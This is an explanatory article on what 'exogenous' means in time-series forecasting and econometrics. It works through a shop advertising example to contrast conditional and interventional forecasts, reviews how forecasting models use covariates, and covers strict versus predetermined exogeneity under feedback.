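# Exogenous variables in time-series forecasting and what exogeneity means causally

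## What it means to call a series exogenous

In time-series forecasting, an exogenous variable is a series that a model uses as an input but does not predict. A forecast of electricity demand might use temperature, and a forecast of supermarket sales might use prices and public holidays. In econometrics, the word has a more demanding meaning, which concerns how the values of the series come about. If a variable is exogenous in this sense, an analyst can justifiably estimate its influence from past data, or predict what would follow from changing it. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) notes that econometricians have defined the word in many ways. A series can satisfy one definition and fail another.

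Suppose a shop forecasts its weekly sales, the target series, and also records how much it spends on advertising each week. Sales ran higher in weeks with more advertising, so adding the advertising series improves the forecast. Forecasting software commonly labels such an added series "exogenous", and the shop's analyst can forecast with it without asking whether advertising is exogenous in any other sense. But if the owner wants to use the fitted model to estimate how much more the shop would sell if it advertised more, the answer depends on whether advertising is exogenous in a sense beyond the software's label.

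### Three everyday senses

In the weakest sense, a series is exogenous if the model takes it as given and uses it to explain the target. *Causal models and predictors*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, lists "exogenous" among many names for an input, along with "predictor", "feature", "driver" and "independent variable". The modeller makes a series exogenous in this sense by deciding not to model it.

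A series can also be called exogenous because its values come from outside the system under study. Rain on the day of a street market is a clear example, because nothing that happens at the stalls affects the weather. Advertising is harder to classify because it depends on how the budget is set. The spending comes from outside if a distant head office fixes it a year ahead, but from inside if the owner raises it after every bad week, because sales in one week then help to determine advertising in the next.

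Statisticians usually use the term differently, to describe how the series relates to whatever the model leaves out. Sales move partly for reasons that aren't in the data, such as a festival in town or a competitor closing for repairs. Advertising is exogenous in this statistical sense if its ups and downs are unrelated to that unexplained part of sales. If a manager hears about the festival and books extra advertising for the same week, advertising is no longer exogenous.

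The statsmodels documentation page *endog, exog, what’s that?* uses all three senses of "exogenous". Statsmodels, a Python package for statistical models, names its two main inputs `endog` and `exog`. The page suggests the "x" in "exogenous" as a memory aid, since `exog` is the x of the regression, but adds that the names "cannot always be interpreted in a formal sense". In one of its examples, users may include past values of the target in `exog` under a suitable assumption about the noise. Last week's sales at a shop can then be `exog` for this week's sales, even though sales are internal to the shop.

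That example also shows that a series can be exogenous in one sense but not in another. Last week's sales come from inside the system but may still be unrelated to the unexplained part of this week's sales. The reverse can happen when the head office fixes advertising spending a year ahead. The decision is made outside the shop and this year's sales cannot influence it, but if the planner used the festival calendar, advertising will be high in the weeks when sales are high for other reasons.

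Whether a variable counts as exogenous also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, gives the example of price. A theory of how firms supply a good can properly take price as given, but a theory that also includes buyers has to explain price. In a standard macroeconomic example, a model of the goods market alone takes the interest rate as given and determines national income, while a model of the money market alone takes income as given and determines the interest rate. When the two are combined, both variables are endogenous, meaning that the model itself determines them.

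### Where the words come from

The vocabulary of exogeneity developed in the 1940s and 1950s around the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago whose members described an economy with systems of simultaneous equations, which must all hold at the same time. "Exogenous" means generated outside the system. Such a system must have as many equations as variables it explains, so the modeler has to specify which variables it explains and which come from outside.

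The distinction also matters for estimation. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) considers a market for a single commodity. One equation gives the quantity that buyers demand at each price, the other gives the quantity that growers supply, and the analyst observes only the points where the two lines cross. The analyst can't recover the slope of either line from these points, however many there are. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. It fits every observation as well as the true one does. But if rainfall enters the supply equation and not the demand equation, it shifts the supply line while the demand line stays where it was. The crossing points then trace out the demand line, and the analyst can recover its slope. The analyst can also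 rule out the prankster's equation, because it contains rainfall.

Koopmans called rainfall exogenous because it affects the market and the market does not affect it. He expressed this mathematically as statistical independence between rainfall and the disturbances, which are the unobserved shifts in the supply and demand lines. He explained in a footnote that if price or quantity helped produce rain, rainfall would also depend on the disturbances, because the disturbances move price and quantity. Independence therefore implies that the market does not influence rainfall. The converse does not hold, because a variable that the market does not affect can still share a cause with the disturbances.

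He also acknowledged that the label is partly a matter of convenience. His next example treats consumers' income as exogenous to the same market "merely for reasons of exposition", although he knew that price and quantity in any market affect income to some extent. A year later Koopmans (1950), in *When is an Equation System Complete for Statistical Purposes?*, identified two principles by which economists decided what to treat as exogenous. The departmental principle covers variables that lie wholly or partly outside economics, such as climate, population, technological change or political events. The causal principle covers variables that influence the others without being influenced by them. Technological change can be exogenous under the first principle but not the second, because firms pay for much of it out of their profits. Koopmans also observed that economists often applied the causal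 principle loosely, when they only presumed the reverse influence to be small.

Thirty years later, Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979) wrote in *Exogeneity* that no unambiguous definition seemed to exist, and proposed that a variable can be exogenous only for a given purpose. They introduced the terms weak, strong and super exogeneity. Leamer found at least three meanings in use. Theorists meant a variable that the theory does not explain, applied econometricians meant one that lets a regression recover the parameters they care about, and time-series analysts meant a condition on the regression's errors. He thought the problem was that no textbook had written down what his colleagues meant, not that they were confused. He defined x as exogenous to y if the distribution of y given x stays the same when someone modifies the process that generates x. In the shop example, advertising is exogenous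 to sales if the old link between them would survive a change in how the shop decides on advertising.

### Sales, advertising and demand

That question has an exact answer in a small artificial shop where every cause is known. The answer uses three statistical ideas. The conditional expectation of sales given advertising is the average of sales over all weeks with a particular amount of advertising. Of all forecasts based on advertising alone, it has the smallest average squared difference from actual sales. A regression estimates it by fitting a line through past data that makes these squared differences as small as possible. The error term is the part of sales due to causes not listed in the equation.

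Let y(t) stand for sales in week t, x(t) for advertising and z(t) for demand, meaning the public's readiness to buy that week for reasons such as the festival. All three measure departures from a normal week, so zero is ordinary and a negative number is below average. Two equations generate the data:

y(t) = ρy(t−1) + βx(t) + γz(t) + u(t)

x(t) = φy(t−1) + αz(t) + v(t)

The owner wants to know β, the effect of advertising, which is how much sales rise for one more unit of advertising when everything else stays the same. The coefficient γ is the effect of demand on sales, and ρ is how much of last week's sales carries over into this week. The second equation is the assignment rule, which sets advertising. If φ is not zero, there is feedback, because the manager reacts to last week's sales. If α is not zero, demand is a common cause of advertising and sales, because the manager also senses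 demand and advertises accordingly. The terms z, u and v are independent of one another and from week to week, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The term u represents luck in sales, and v represents whim in the advertising budget.

Set ρ = φ = 0, so that the past plays no part. Let β = 1, γ = 2 and α = 1, and suppose the analyst has no column for demand. Then

y = x + 2z + u and x = z + v.

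The true effect of advertising is 1. But a week with x = 1 is also a week with news about demand. Advertising is the sum of demand and whim, which have equal variance, so the best guess is that half of the extra unit came from demand: z is 1/2 on average. Demand counts double in sales, which adds 2 × 1/2 = 1. Expected sales given x = 1 are therefore 1 + 1 = 2, and the same reasoning gives 2x for any x. The general formula for the slope, with no feedback and no carry-over, is

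β + γα · Var(z)/Var(x),

which here is 1 + 2 × 1 × 1/2 = 2. The second term vanishes if α is 0, because the manager then ignores demand, or if γ is 0, because demand then does nothing to sales.

For forecasting, 2 is the right slope. The forecast error is then y − 2x = z − v + u, the sum of three independent noises, so the mean squared error is 3. Using the true effect, 1, as the slope gives an error of y − x = 2z + u and a mean squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. The forecast is worse on average because it ignores the information that advertising gives about demand.

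Now suppose the shop sets advertising by lottery, with the same variance of 2. Sales still follow the first equation, but x no longer helps predict z. With a slope of 1, the forecast error is still 2z + u, and the mean squared error is 5. With a slope of 2, the forecast error is 2z + u − x, and the mean squared error is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7.

| How the shop sets advertising | Error if the forecast ignores advertising | Error with slope 1 | Error with slope 2 |
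|---|---|---|---|
| Manager responds to demand | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Lottery with the same variance | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Each slope forecasts better in its own setting. The slope of 2 had cut the error from 11 to 3, but under the lottery it does no better than leaving advertising out. Using it to decide how much to advertise can also lose money. Suppose one unit is 1,000 euros for both series and the shop keeps 60 cents of every euro of sales before advertising costs. With a slope of 2, another 1,000 euros of advertising would bring in 2,000 euros of sales and 1,200 euros of margin, for a profit of 200. It actually brings in 1,000 euros of sales and 600 of margin, so the shop loses 400.

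The owner would not have discovered the problem from a longer history, because more weeks under the same manager would only bring the estimate closer to 2. A column for z would have helped, since a regression on both x and z gives coefficients of 1 and 2 and reduces the error to 1.

Checking the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values, would not have revealed the problem either. Least squares makes them uncorrelated with the regressor in any data set, whatever caused the data. Here the residuals are z − v + u, and their covariance with advertising, x = z + v, is 1 − 1 = 0. An analyst might plot them against advertising, find no relation, and conclude that advertising is exogenous in the statistical sense. But the error in the equation with the true effect is 2z + u, whose covariance with advertising is 2. Pollock's lecture notes, *Weak Exogeneity*, distinguish the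 two terms: the disturbance of a structural equation collects the effects of omitted causes, while a prediction error is uncorrelated with the regressors by construction. Leamer pointed out that anyone can rewrite the same equation with a different coefficient and a different error, so the question of whether x is unrelated to "the error" has no answer until someone specifies the coefficient.

In this version of the shop, φ is zero, so sales never influence advertising, though advertising does influence sales. Advertising therefore satisfies Koopmans's causal principle, but the regression estimate is still off by a factor of two.

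### Observing a value and setting it

A conditional forecast, written E[y | x], is the expected target given that x is observed to take a certain value under the usual assignment rule. An interventional forecast, written E[y | do(x)], is the expected target if somebody sets x to that value by hand. The do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the shop example, it means deleting the second equation, putting the chosen number in place of x, and leaving the first equation and the distribution of z unchanged. For one unit of advertising above normal, E[y | x = 1] is 2 and E[y | do(x = 1)] is 1, which match the two slopes. The lottery in the table makes such an intervention every week. When y has the same distribution whether x is observed or set, analysts can estimate the result of an experiment from ordinary data. *Exogeneity Revisited* (Pearl, 2010) gives this equality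 as the formula for causal exogeneity.

The distinction predates the notation. In November 1941 Jakob Marschak, who would soon direct the Cowles Commission, wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation for money to hire the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) reprints part of the note. Marschak wrote that Haavelmo was one of very few people who understood the difference between predicting events that nobody controls, the "meteorological" problem, and estimating what a government policy would do, the "engineering" problem. He added that the regression coefficients relevant to the two problems are often numerically quite different. The shop's 2 and 1 are an example.

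*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) describes the same structure in retail pricing. Retailers may discount more deeply when they expect a good week. With x as the logarithm of price, α is then negative, and by the formula above the fitted slope exaggerates how far sales would fall after a price rise. To test forecasting models on this problem, Hong and colleagues simulated a market for facial tissues in two versions that shared every random draw and differed only in whether discounts deepened with unobserved demand. More data generally improved the sales forecasts in both. In the version where prices responded to demand, more data did not improve the models' predictions of the effect of a 10 percent price change unless the researchers supplied extra information designed to isolate the effect of price.

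Nobody knows the true effect of price in real sales records, so the test was only whether predicted sales fell after a 10 percent price rise, as they should. The best forecaster for snack crackers, a pretrained time-series model called Chronos-2, predicted a fall in 83 percent of cases. The best for breakfast cereals, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, did so in 84 percent. Double machine learning, an econometric method for estimating effects, had forecast errors 20 to 26 percent larger but got the direction right every time. The test is a little harsh on the forecasters, since a prediction of unchanged sales counted as a mistake, and a model may fail to react to a modest price change for reasons unrelated to hidden demand.

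Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, comes closer to isolating hidden demand as the source of the error, using almost the same equations as the shop example. A hidden z drives both x and y one step later, and the true effect of x is 1. Bai gave forecasting models a history of the series and two future paths for x, one higher than the other, and took the difference between the two forecasts as the model's estimate of the effect of changing x. He repeated this with histories in which α was 0. A model that had worked out the effect of x would give the same estimate in both cases. Four current models (Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 with its add-on for outside series) gave different estimates. The gap grew with α and γ much as the bias of an ordinary regression does, and was 1.0 to 1.6 times the size of that bias. The models' predictions for do(x) were close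 to E[y | x], or even further from the true effect.

The shop can use its advertising series x to forecast next week's sales while the manager keeps the same budget rule, to estimate β, to forecast sales after a new manager changes the rule, or to predict sales under a plan nobody has tried. Under the old rule, the slope that gave the best forecasts was wrong for the owner's question, so a condition that one use requires may be irrelevant to another.

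## How forecasting models use outside series

Forecasting packages define "exogenous" series in different ways. Salesforce's *Forecasting With Exogenous Regressors*, a tutorial for an open-source forecasting library, defines exogenous regressors as variables "whose values we know a priori". A series can meet this condition however its values arose, as long as the user knows them in advance. MathWorks' *Regression Models with Time Series Errors* describes software that treats predictors as nonstochastic, meaning fixed numbers without a probability distribution. Fixed numbers cannot correlate with an error term, so the procedure gives no warning of the hidden demand that doubled the shop's advertising estimate.

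In machine learning, too, "exogenous" describes a series' role in the model. *DAG* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network for forecasting with outside series. It defines the endogenous series as the one to forecast and the exogenous series as others that may influence it. For eight standard test datasets, the researchers took the last column as the target and treated all the other columns as exogenous. In one of these datasets, Exchange, every column is a currency's exchange rate. If the researchers had picked the first column instead, the last currency would have become exogenous. A more neutral word is "covariate", which means any series other than the target that a forecasting model takes in.

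### Known-future, past-only and static covariates

In practice, the most useful way to distinguish covariates is by when their values become available. A known-future covariate has values for the whole forecast period when the forecast is made. Public holidays are the standard example, and the shop's advertising is another if the head office fixes the budget a year ahead. A past-only covariate, such as the number of people who walked past the shop each day, has values only up to the present. A static covariate, such as the shop's floor area, doesn't change over time. It cannot help a model fitted to one shop, since a constant explains no variation, but it can help a model trained on hundreds of shops. The neural network NBEATSx accepts both static and time-varying covariates, according to *Select, then Balance* (2025).

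Weather is harder to classify because next week's temperature is unknown, but forecasts of it are available. *XMatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts as future covariates both values that are available in advance and values that a dedicated forecasting system can estimate. Strictly, the known-future covariate is then the temperature forecast, which is a different series from the temperature. A covariate's type can also depend on the forecast horizon. A grid operator's prediction of tomorrow's electricity load is a known-future covariate for forecasting tomorrow's price, but it gives no values for the rest of the month.

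### Two meanings of the coefficient on x

The simplest model with a covariate is the ARX model, a regression of the target on its own past and on an outside series:

y(t) = ρy(t−1) + βx(t) + u(t)

where u is noise. The shop's sales equation has this form, with hidden demand as an extra term. A close relative is the regression with autoregressive errors:

y(t) = βx(t) + n(t), n(t) = ρn(t−1) + u(t)

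Here only n, the part of the target that x does not explain, carries over from one week to the next. The general version, regression with ARIMA errors, allows n to follow an autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) process, which can depend on several past values and past noise terms and can drift over time.

The two models look interchangeable, but β has a different meaning in each. Take β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and raise x by one unit for a single week. In the ARX model y rises by 1 in that week, by 0.5 in the next, then by 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. If x stays one unit higher for good, y settles β/(1−ρ) = 2 units higher. In the regression with autoregressive errors, y rises by 1 in the week of the change and by nothing afterwards, and a lasting rise in x raises y by 1. Replacing n(t−1) with y(t−1) − βx(t−1) gives the reason:

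y(t) = ρy(t−1) + βx(t) − ρβx(t−1) + u(t)

The third term, which the ARX model lacks, cancels the carry-over from last week's x.

In *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010), republished on R-bloggers, the statistician Rob Hyndman pointed out that β in an ARX-type model is not the effect on y of a one-unit increase in x. The equation also contains past values of y, so β can be interpreted only for given values of that past. He saw little difference in forecasting ability between this kind of model and a regression with ARIMA errors, but preferred the regression, whose coefficient keeps its ordinary meaning. MathWorks' *Alternative ARIMA Model Representations* gives the same advice. R-bloggers' *ARMAX Offerings Remain a Muddle* (2024) returned to the subject and criticized software.

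An analyst who cares about more than the forecast can choose between the models by considering how long the effect of x lasts. If an advertisement still brings in customers two weeks later, the regression with autoregressive errors is wrong. The ARX model forces the effect of advertising to fade at the same rate as the effect of a lucky week. Hyndman's note describes the more general transfer function model of Box and Jenkins, in which the effect of x can arrive late and fade at its own rate.

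Neither form corrects for hidden demand. When ρ = 0, the two models are identical, and both give the shop's misleading slope of 2.

### How neural forecasters treat the target and the covariates

Many recent neural forecasters are Transformers, which represent the input as a set of vectors called tokens. In an operation called attention, the network updates each token with a weighted average of others, using weights it computes from the data. In one such model, iTransformer, each series becomes one token and every token can draw on every other, so the model handles the target series the same way as the outside series.

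TimeXer, from 2024, represents the target series in more detail than the covariates. It splits the target's history into short patches and turns each into a token, but it compresses each covariate's whole history into a single token. Self-attention among the patches picks up patterns over time in the target. Cross-attention then brings in the covariates through an additional token that represents the whole target series. Information flows only from the covariates to the target. This design reduces computation, since the network does not have to forecast the covariates, and it lets TimeXer use covariates that do not line up with the target step by step. The one-way flow is built into the network whatever the causal direction, so a TimeXer model that forecasts sales from advertising would have the same structure even if sales drove advertising.

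Pretrained forecasters learn from large collections of series and then forecast a new one without further training. Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues (2026) note in *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* that most of these models, including the original Chronos and TimesFM, either ignore covariates or need extra training to use them. Chronos-2, Moirai and TabPFN-TS accept covariates directly. Potapczynski and colleagues built ApolloPFN, which learns from artificial data and uses the covariates' future values when they are available.

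ApolloPFN's training data comes from a program that draws a random network of variables, all descended from one root, and computes each variable from its direct causes plus noise, much as the shop's equations do. The program then randomly picks some of the descendants as covariates and another as the target. A covariate can therefore cause the target, be an effect of it, or only share an ancestor with it. The root is never a covariate, so the covariates and the target always have a common ancestor that the forecaster isn't given. ApolloPFN is trained to predict the target as accurately as possible from the covariates, whichever of these relations holds. Although causal equations generate all the data, ApolloPFN learns to make conditional forecasts. This fits Bai's finding that pretrained models misestimate the effect of setting x by hand.

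### Forecasts made before and after the covariate is known

*Forecasting with regression*, part of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, distinguishes two kinds of forecast. An ex ante forecast uses only what was known when the forecast was made. An ex post forecast also uses the actual values of the covariates over the forecast period, but not those of the target. Comparing the two helps separate model errors from errors in forecasting the covariates. The two forecasts are the same when the only covariates are calendar variables, because their future values are already known.

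The gap can be large even when the model is perfect. Let x be tomorrow's temperature and y tomorrow's electricity demand on summer days, both measured as departures from normal, with

y = 2x + u

and noise u of variance 1. Let x have variance 4, of which the weather service can foresee a part f with variance 3 and cannot foresee a part e with variance 1. The past of y says nothing about x.

With the true temperature x, the forecast 2x misses only u, and the mean squared error is 1. With the weather forecast f in its place, the forecast is 2f and the error is 2e + u, with variance 4 + 1 = 5. Without any temperature data, the best forecast is zero and the error is 2x + u, with variance 16 + 1 = 17. Even a temperature forecast is therefore useful, since it cuts the mean squared error from 17 to 5. But an evaluation that uses the recorded temperature gives an error of 1, which nobody could have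 achieved on the day.

The prediction intervals are also too narrow. According to *Forecasting*, another part of the textbook, intervals from these regressions ignore the uncertainty in the covariate's forecast. In the example, a 95 percent interval computed from the noise alone is 2f ± 1.96. If all the variables are normally distributed, it contains the true value only about 62 percent of the time.

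One solution is to regress y on values of x that are already available, such as using today's temperature to forecast tomorrow's y. Another is to train on archived forecasts of x. In the example above, the weather service's error e is unrelated to its forecast f, so regressing y on f still gives a slope of 2, but the estimated error variance is now 5, which reflects the error the model will have in use.

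Many forecasts are worse than that because they add errors of their own. Suppose the available forecast is w = x + m, where m is independent noise of variance 1. A model trained on actual temperatures applies the slope 2 to w, and its mean squared error is again 5. A model trained on archived values of w estimates a smaller slope, 8/5 = 1.6, because the noise makes w vary more than the temperature does, and its error is 4.2. If m has variance 4, the same as the temperature, the first model's error is 17, no better than with no covariate. The second model estimates a slope of 1 and has an error of 9. Training on archived forecasts also corrects for a constant bias, such as a forecast that is always a degree too warm.

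Archived forecasts are therefore better training data when the forecasts of x are noisy or biased and the archive resembles what the model will receive in use, with the same source and lead time. Lead time matters because a forecast for next week is noisier than one for tomorrow. Actual values are better if the weather service has improved so much that a model trained on its old forecasts would give the new ones too little weight. They are also better for estimating how demand responds to temperature, because the slope of 1.6 works well for forecasting but understates the response.

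### How much covariates help, and how they do harm

*Lift Out, Kick In* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eighteen existing models on five datasets of sales, taxi and ride-hailing traffic, and bicycle rentals. The table gives the lowest mean squared error in three of the paper's model groups, on data rescaled so that always predicting the average would score roughly 1.

| Dataset | Target's past only | With past covariates | With known-future covariates as inputs |
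|---|---|---|---|
| Rossmann (drugstore sales) | 0.202 | 0.197 | 0.055 |
| Seoul Bike (rentals) | 0.654 | 0.686 | 0.208 |
| Ride-Hailing | 0.217 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| TaxiBJ (taxi flows in Beijing) | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.054 |
| M5 (Walmart sales) | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.031 |

Known-future covariates cut the error by almost three quarters on Rossmann, whose records include promotions and closing days, but made almost no difference on M5. Past covariates hardly helped on any dataset. The comparison is rough because the groups of models differ in architecture as well as in the information they use. The Seoul data contain recorded weather rather than weather forecasts, so part of the gain there may come from information that would not have been available at forecast time. Although the average effect on M5 was small, the effect on single products can be large. Potapczynski and colleagues give an example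 in which a forecaster without access to the price wrongly predicted that a product's sales would fall.

Qiu and colleagues come close to measuring the gap between ex post and ex ante accuracy. They first gave DAG the future values of the covariates, then withheld those values and had it use its own forecasts of them.

| Target | Horizon | Error with future covariates supplied | Error with DAG's own forecasts of them | Increase |
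|---|---|---|---|---|
| German electricity price | 24 hours | 0.277 | 0.420 | 52% |
| | 360 hours | 0.462 | 0.786 | 70% |
| PJM electricity price (eastern US) | 24 hours | 0.057 | 0.072 | 26% |
| | 360 hours | 0.130 | 0.182 | 40% |
| Colbún reservoir, Chile | 10 days | 0.061 | 0.070 | 15% |
| | 30 days | 0.135 | 0.180 | 33% |

The gap is wider at the longer horizon in every case. The electricity covariates are forecasts of load and generation that grid operators publish a day ahead. The 24-hour results with supplied covariates are therefore ex ante forecasts, and the increase in error when the network forecasts the covariates itself measures how much better the published forecasts are than its own. At 360 hours, or fifteen days, most of those day-ahead figures would not yet be available, so the lower error can't be achieved in practice.

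Covariates can also become unreliable after training. In *Exogenous Dropout*, Hu and Ai (2026) trained forecasters on five electricity markets, then corrupted the covariates in the test data by adding random noise as large as each covariate's normal variation, shifting them by 3 to 24 hours, or setting them all to zero. They compared the errors with those of PatchTST, a network that uses only the target's past. A positive number in the table means that the forecaster would have done better to ignore the covariates.

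| Model | Clean | Noisy | Shifted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeXer | −18% | +34% | +19% | +28% |
| DAG | −28% | +32% | +25% | +24% |
| TimeXer, trained with dropout | −17% | +25% | +7% | +13% |
| DAG, trained with dropout | −26% | +3% | −8% | −4% |

At each training step, dropout set each covariate to zero over its whole length with probability 0.3 and scaled up the rest to compensate. This reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly and removed most of the harm that noise did to DAG. It also helped more than an architecture that Hu and Ai designed to limit the covariates' influence. The noise in the test was as large as the signal, and a working weather or load forecast is much more accurate than that. Still, the result agrees with the temperature example, where a model trained on perfect covariates gained nothing from a forecast that noisy. Dropout and archived forecasts are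 both ways to train the model on covariates as unreliable as the ones it will receive in use, but archived forecasts contain the real errors.

Even clean covariates did not always help. In the electricity markets, iTransformer, given the same data, had errors 16 percent above PatchTST's. For a Chilean reservoir and a German weather station, Hu and Ai supplied the recorded future values of the covariates, as is usual on these benchmarks, so their clean results there are ex post. Even so, TimeXer's error at the weather station was 9 percent above PatchTST's.

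### Covariate links that papers call causal

Qiu and colleagues first presented DAG as a "Dual Causal Network" with two modules for "causal discovery". One module learns to forecast the covariates' future from their past, and DAG reuses the matrices that determine that module's attention weights to forecast the target from its own past. The other module learns to predict the target's past from the covariates' past, and DAG reuses its matrices to predict the target's future from the covariates' future. Both modules learn by reducing prediction error. The method doesn't involve changing a covariate to observe the effect or looking for common causes.

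The evidence behind the design is also about association. The researchers measured "temporal causality" with a Granger test, which asks whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another. They measured "channel causality" between covariates and target with the Pearson correlation, which is the same in both directions and so cannot show which series influences which. When they removed the causal modules, the average error over four datasets rose from 0.252 to 0.273. Most of the increase came from the Electricity dataset, where the error rose from 0.246 to 0.313. On the other three, it changed by 0.018 or less.

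The test shows that sharing the matrices can improve forecasts, but even a large gain would not show that the links are causal. In the shop example, the slope of 2 would have given better forecasts than the true effect. When *DAG* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, "Causal" in its title had been changed to "Correlation", which describes the method better.

Other papers also use "causal" loosely. *Beyond All-to-All* (2025) proposes a "causal-aligned" Transformer but acknowledges that its Granger analysis examines predictive dependence and does not establish structural causal relations. The 2026 paper on the XLinear model refers to "asymmetric causal relationships" such as the influence of local weather on a lake's surface temperature. That direction is right, but we know it from physics, and a gain in forecast accuracy adds no evidence for it.

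*A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) argues that causal information improves forecasting accuracy, and describes models that first search for causal links and then keep only the variables that have them. Discarding irrelevant inputs can help when data are short, but a filter that kept only true causes would also discard some useful predictors. Suppose the shop sets advertising by lottery, so that a forecast from advertising alone has an error variance of 5. The town publishes the number of festival permits for the coming week, w = z + e, where z is the hidden demand and e is noise of variance 1. The permits do not cause the shop's sales, yet the forecast x + w has the error z − e + u, with variance 3. The filter would drop the permits and return the error variance to 5.

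*Correlation, causation and forecasting* makes the same point with drownings at a beach resort, which can be forecast reasonably well from ice-cream sales. Temperature and visitor numbers would probably be better predictors because they are more directly related to why people swim, but they help only if the forecaster can get them in time. By contrast, part of XMatch, a model by Zhang and colleagues, does not model how the covariates influence the target. It finds past occasions when the covariates moved as they are expected to move now, and uses what the target did then. XMatch outperformed existing models on twelve datasets.

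A plain forecast thus needs x, or a usable forecast of x, to be available on time, and it needs the relation between x and y to stay as it was in the training data. That relation can change even when the effect of x on y does not. In the shop, the slope of 2 no longer held when a lottery replaced the manager, although advertising worked exactly as before. Causal knowledge can help a forecaster judge whether such a change is likely. For instance, the permits would stop helping to predict sales if the town began to issue them for events that draw no crowd. To forecast next week's sales under the present rules, though, the forecaster needs only the number of permits and a record of how sales have moved with it.

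## Exogeneity as a condition on the error term

To estimate the effect of x, and not just forecast with it, an analyst has to consider how x relates to the error term, which contains the causes that the equation leaves out. In a time series, x can be related to the errors in some periods and not others. For example, this week's advertising may be unrelated to this week's error but strongly related to last week's. Econometricians therefore distinguish two exogeneity conditions, which differ in which errors x must be unrelated to.

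### Predetermined and strictly exogenous

Write ε(t) for the error at date t. In the conventional definitions, which Pollock sets out, x is predetermined if

Cov(x(t), ε(t+k)) = 0 for k = 0, 1, 2, …

so that x is uncorrelated with the error of the same date and of every later date. It is strictly exogenous if the covariance is zero for every k, including negative values, so that x is uncorrelated with past errors too.

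Many textbooks state the conditions in reverse, starting from the error. *Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects*, a set of lecture slides for Stock and Watson's econometrics textbook, calls x exogenous in the "past and present" sense if the error has mean zero given current and past values of x. Other textbooks call this sequential exogeneity. Strict exogeneity also conditions on future values of x, because x is uncorrelated with past errors exactly when the error is uncorrelated with future x. A conditional mean of zero is slightly stronger than zero correlation, since it also excludes curved relations, but the two are equivalent in a linear system with normal variables like the shop's. *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity* (2023) calls predetermined regressors "weakly exogenous", a term Engle, Hendry and Richard gave a different meaning that depends on the parameters of interest.

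In the shop, an analyst with no column for demand has the error ε(t) = γz(t) + u(t), and

Cov(x(t), ε(t)) = αγ · Var(z).

If α and γ are both nonzero, advertising is neither predetermined nor strictly exogenous. Now let the manager ignore demand (α = 0) but react to last week's sales (φ ≠ 0). Advertising then consists of last week's sales and this week's whim, and neither has anything to do with this week's error or any later one. Advertising is predetermined. But last week's sales contain last week's error, so

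Cov(x(t+1), ε(t)) = φ · Var(ε),

and strict exogeneity fails. Pollock's example of the same pattern is a farm market in which growers decide how much to produce from last season's price. Supply is predetermined in the demand equation, and it would be strictly exogenous only if growers paid no attention to earlier prices. By the same logic, last week's sales can never be a strictly exogenous regressor for this week's, because they contain last week's error.

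With errors that are independent from week to week, ordinary least squares needs only a predetermined x to be consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches the true effect as the data grow. In short samples, however, feedback from past errors to x can still bias the estimate. Suppose a shop has two weeks of data, and luck adds or subtracts one unit of sales each week with equal probability. The shop spends one unit on advertising in the first week. In the second, it spends two units if the first week was lucky and nothing if it was unlucky. After a lucky start, the second week's data reduce the effect of the first week's luck on the estimate, and the slope of a line fitted through the origin is on average 0.2 too high. After an unlucky start, the second week doesn't affect the estimate, and the slope is 1 too low. Overall, the estimate is 0.4 too low on average. This bias normally fades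 in longer samples, but *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity* found that it need not fade when the number of regressors is large.

### Advertising that reacts to last week's sales

Feedback does more damage when luck persists, for instance because a competitor stays closed for several weeks. The regression with autoregressive errors describes this situation:

y(t) = βx(t) + n(t), n(t) = ρn(t−1) + u(t), x(t) = φy(t−1) + v(t).

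Let c be the covariance between this week's advertising and this week's error n. Advertising contains φ times last week's sales, and this week's error contains ρ times last week's, so

c = φρ · Cov(y(t−1), n(t−1)) = φρ · (βc + Var(n)).

Solving for c gives

c = φρ · Var(n) / (1 − φρβ),

which is zero only if either the feedback or the persistence is absent. With both present, x is not even predetermined with respect to n. Suppose β = 1, ρ = 0.5, u and v have variance 1, and the manager advertises more after bad weeks, with φ = −0.5. Then Var(n) = 4/3, c = −4/15 and Var(x) = 1.6, and ordinary least squares converges to 1 − (4/15)/1.6 = 5/6. With ρ = 0.8 it converges to 0.54. Engle, Hendry and Richard included a system of this form, as Example 3.3, in the 1983 version of their paper.

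The cure is to model the persistence. Subtracting ρ times last week's equation from this week's gives

y(t) − ρy(t−1) = β[x(t) − ρx(t−1)] + u(t).

This step is called quasi-differencing, and regression on the transformed data is a form of generalized least squares (GLS). The remaining error, u(t), is luck that is new this week. The manager chose x(t) and x(t−1) before u(t) occurred, so their covariance with u(t) is zero and the estimate converges to β.

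The analyst must estimate ρ, usually by the Cochrane–Orcutt procedure, which uses the residuals of ordinary least squares. Here least squares gives the wrong slope, so its residuals give a ρ of about 0.42 instead of 0.5, and the second step converges to 0.986. Repeating both steps brings the result to 0.999. *Finite-Sample Properties of Model Specification Tests for Multivariate Dynamic Regression Models* (2026) makes the general point for systems of several equations: if the first step is inconsistent, using its residuals to correct for autocorrelation may not restore consistency. It is simpler to regress y(t) on y(t−1), x(t) and x(t−1) together. The new luck u(t) is uncorrelated with all three, so the coefficient on x(t) converges to β. *Feasible GLS for Time Series Regression* (Perron and González-Coya, 2022) gives conditions under which GLS is valid even though the regressors respond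 to past shocks, and a procedure that does not require the analyst to know whether they do.

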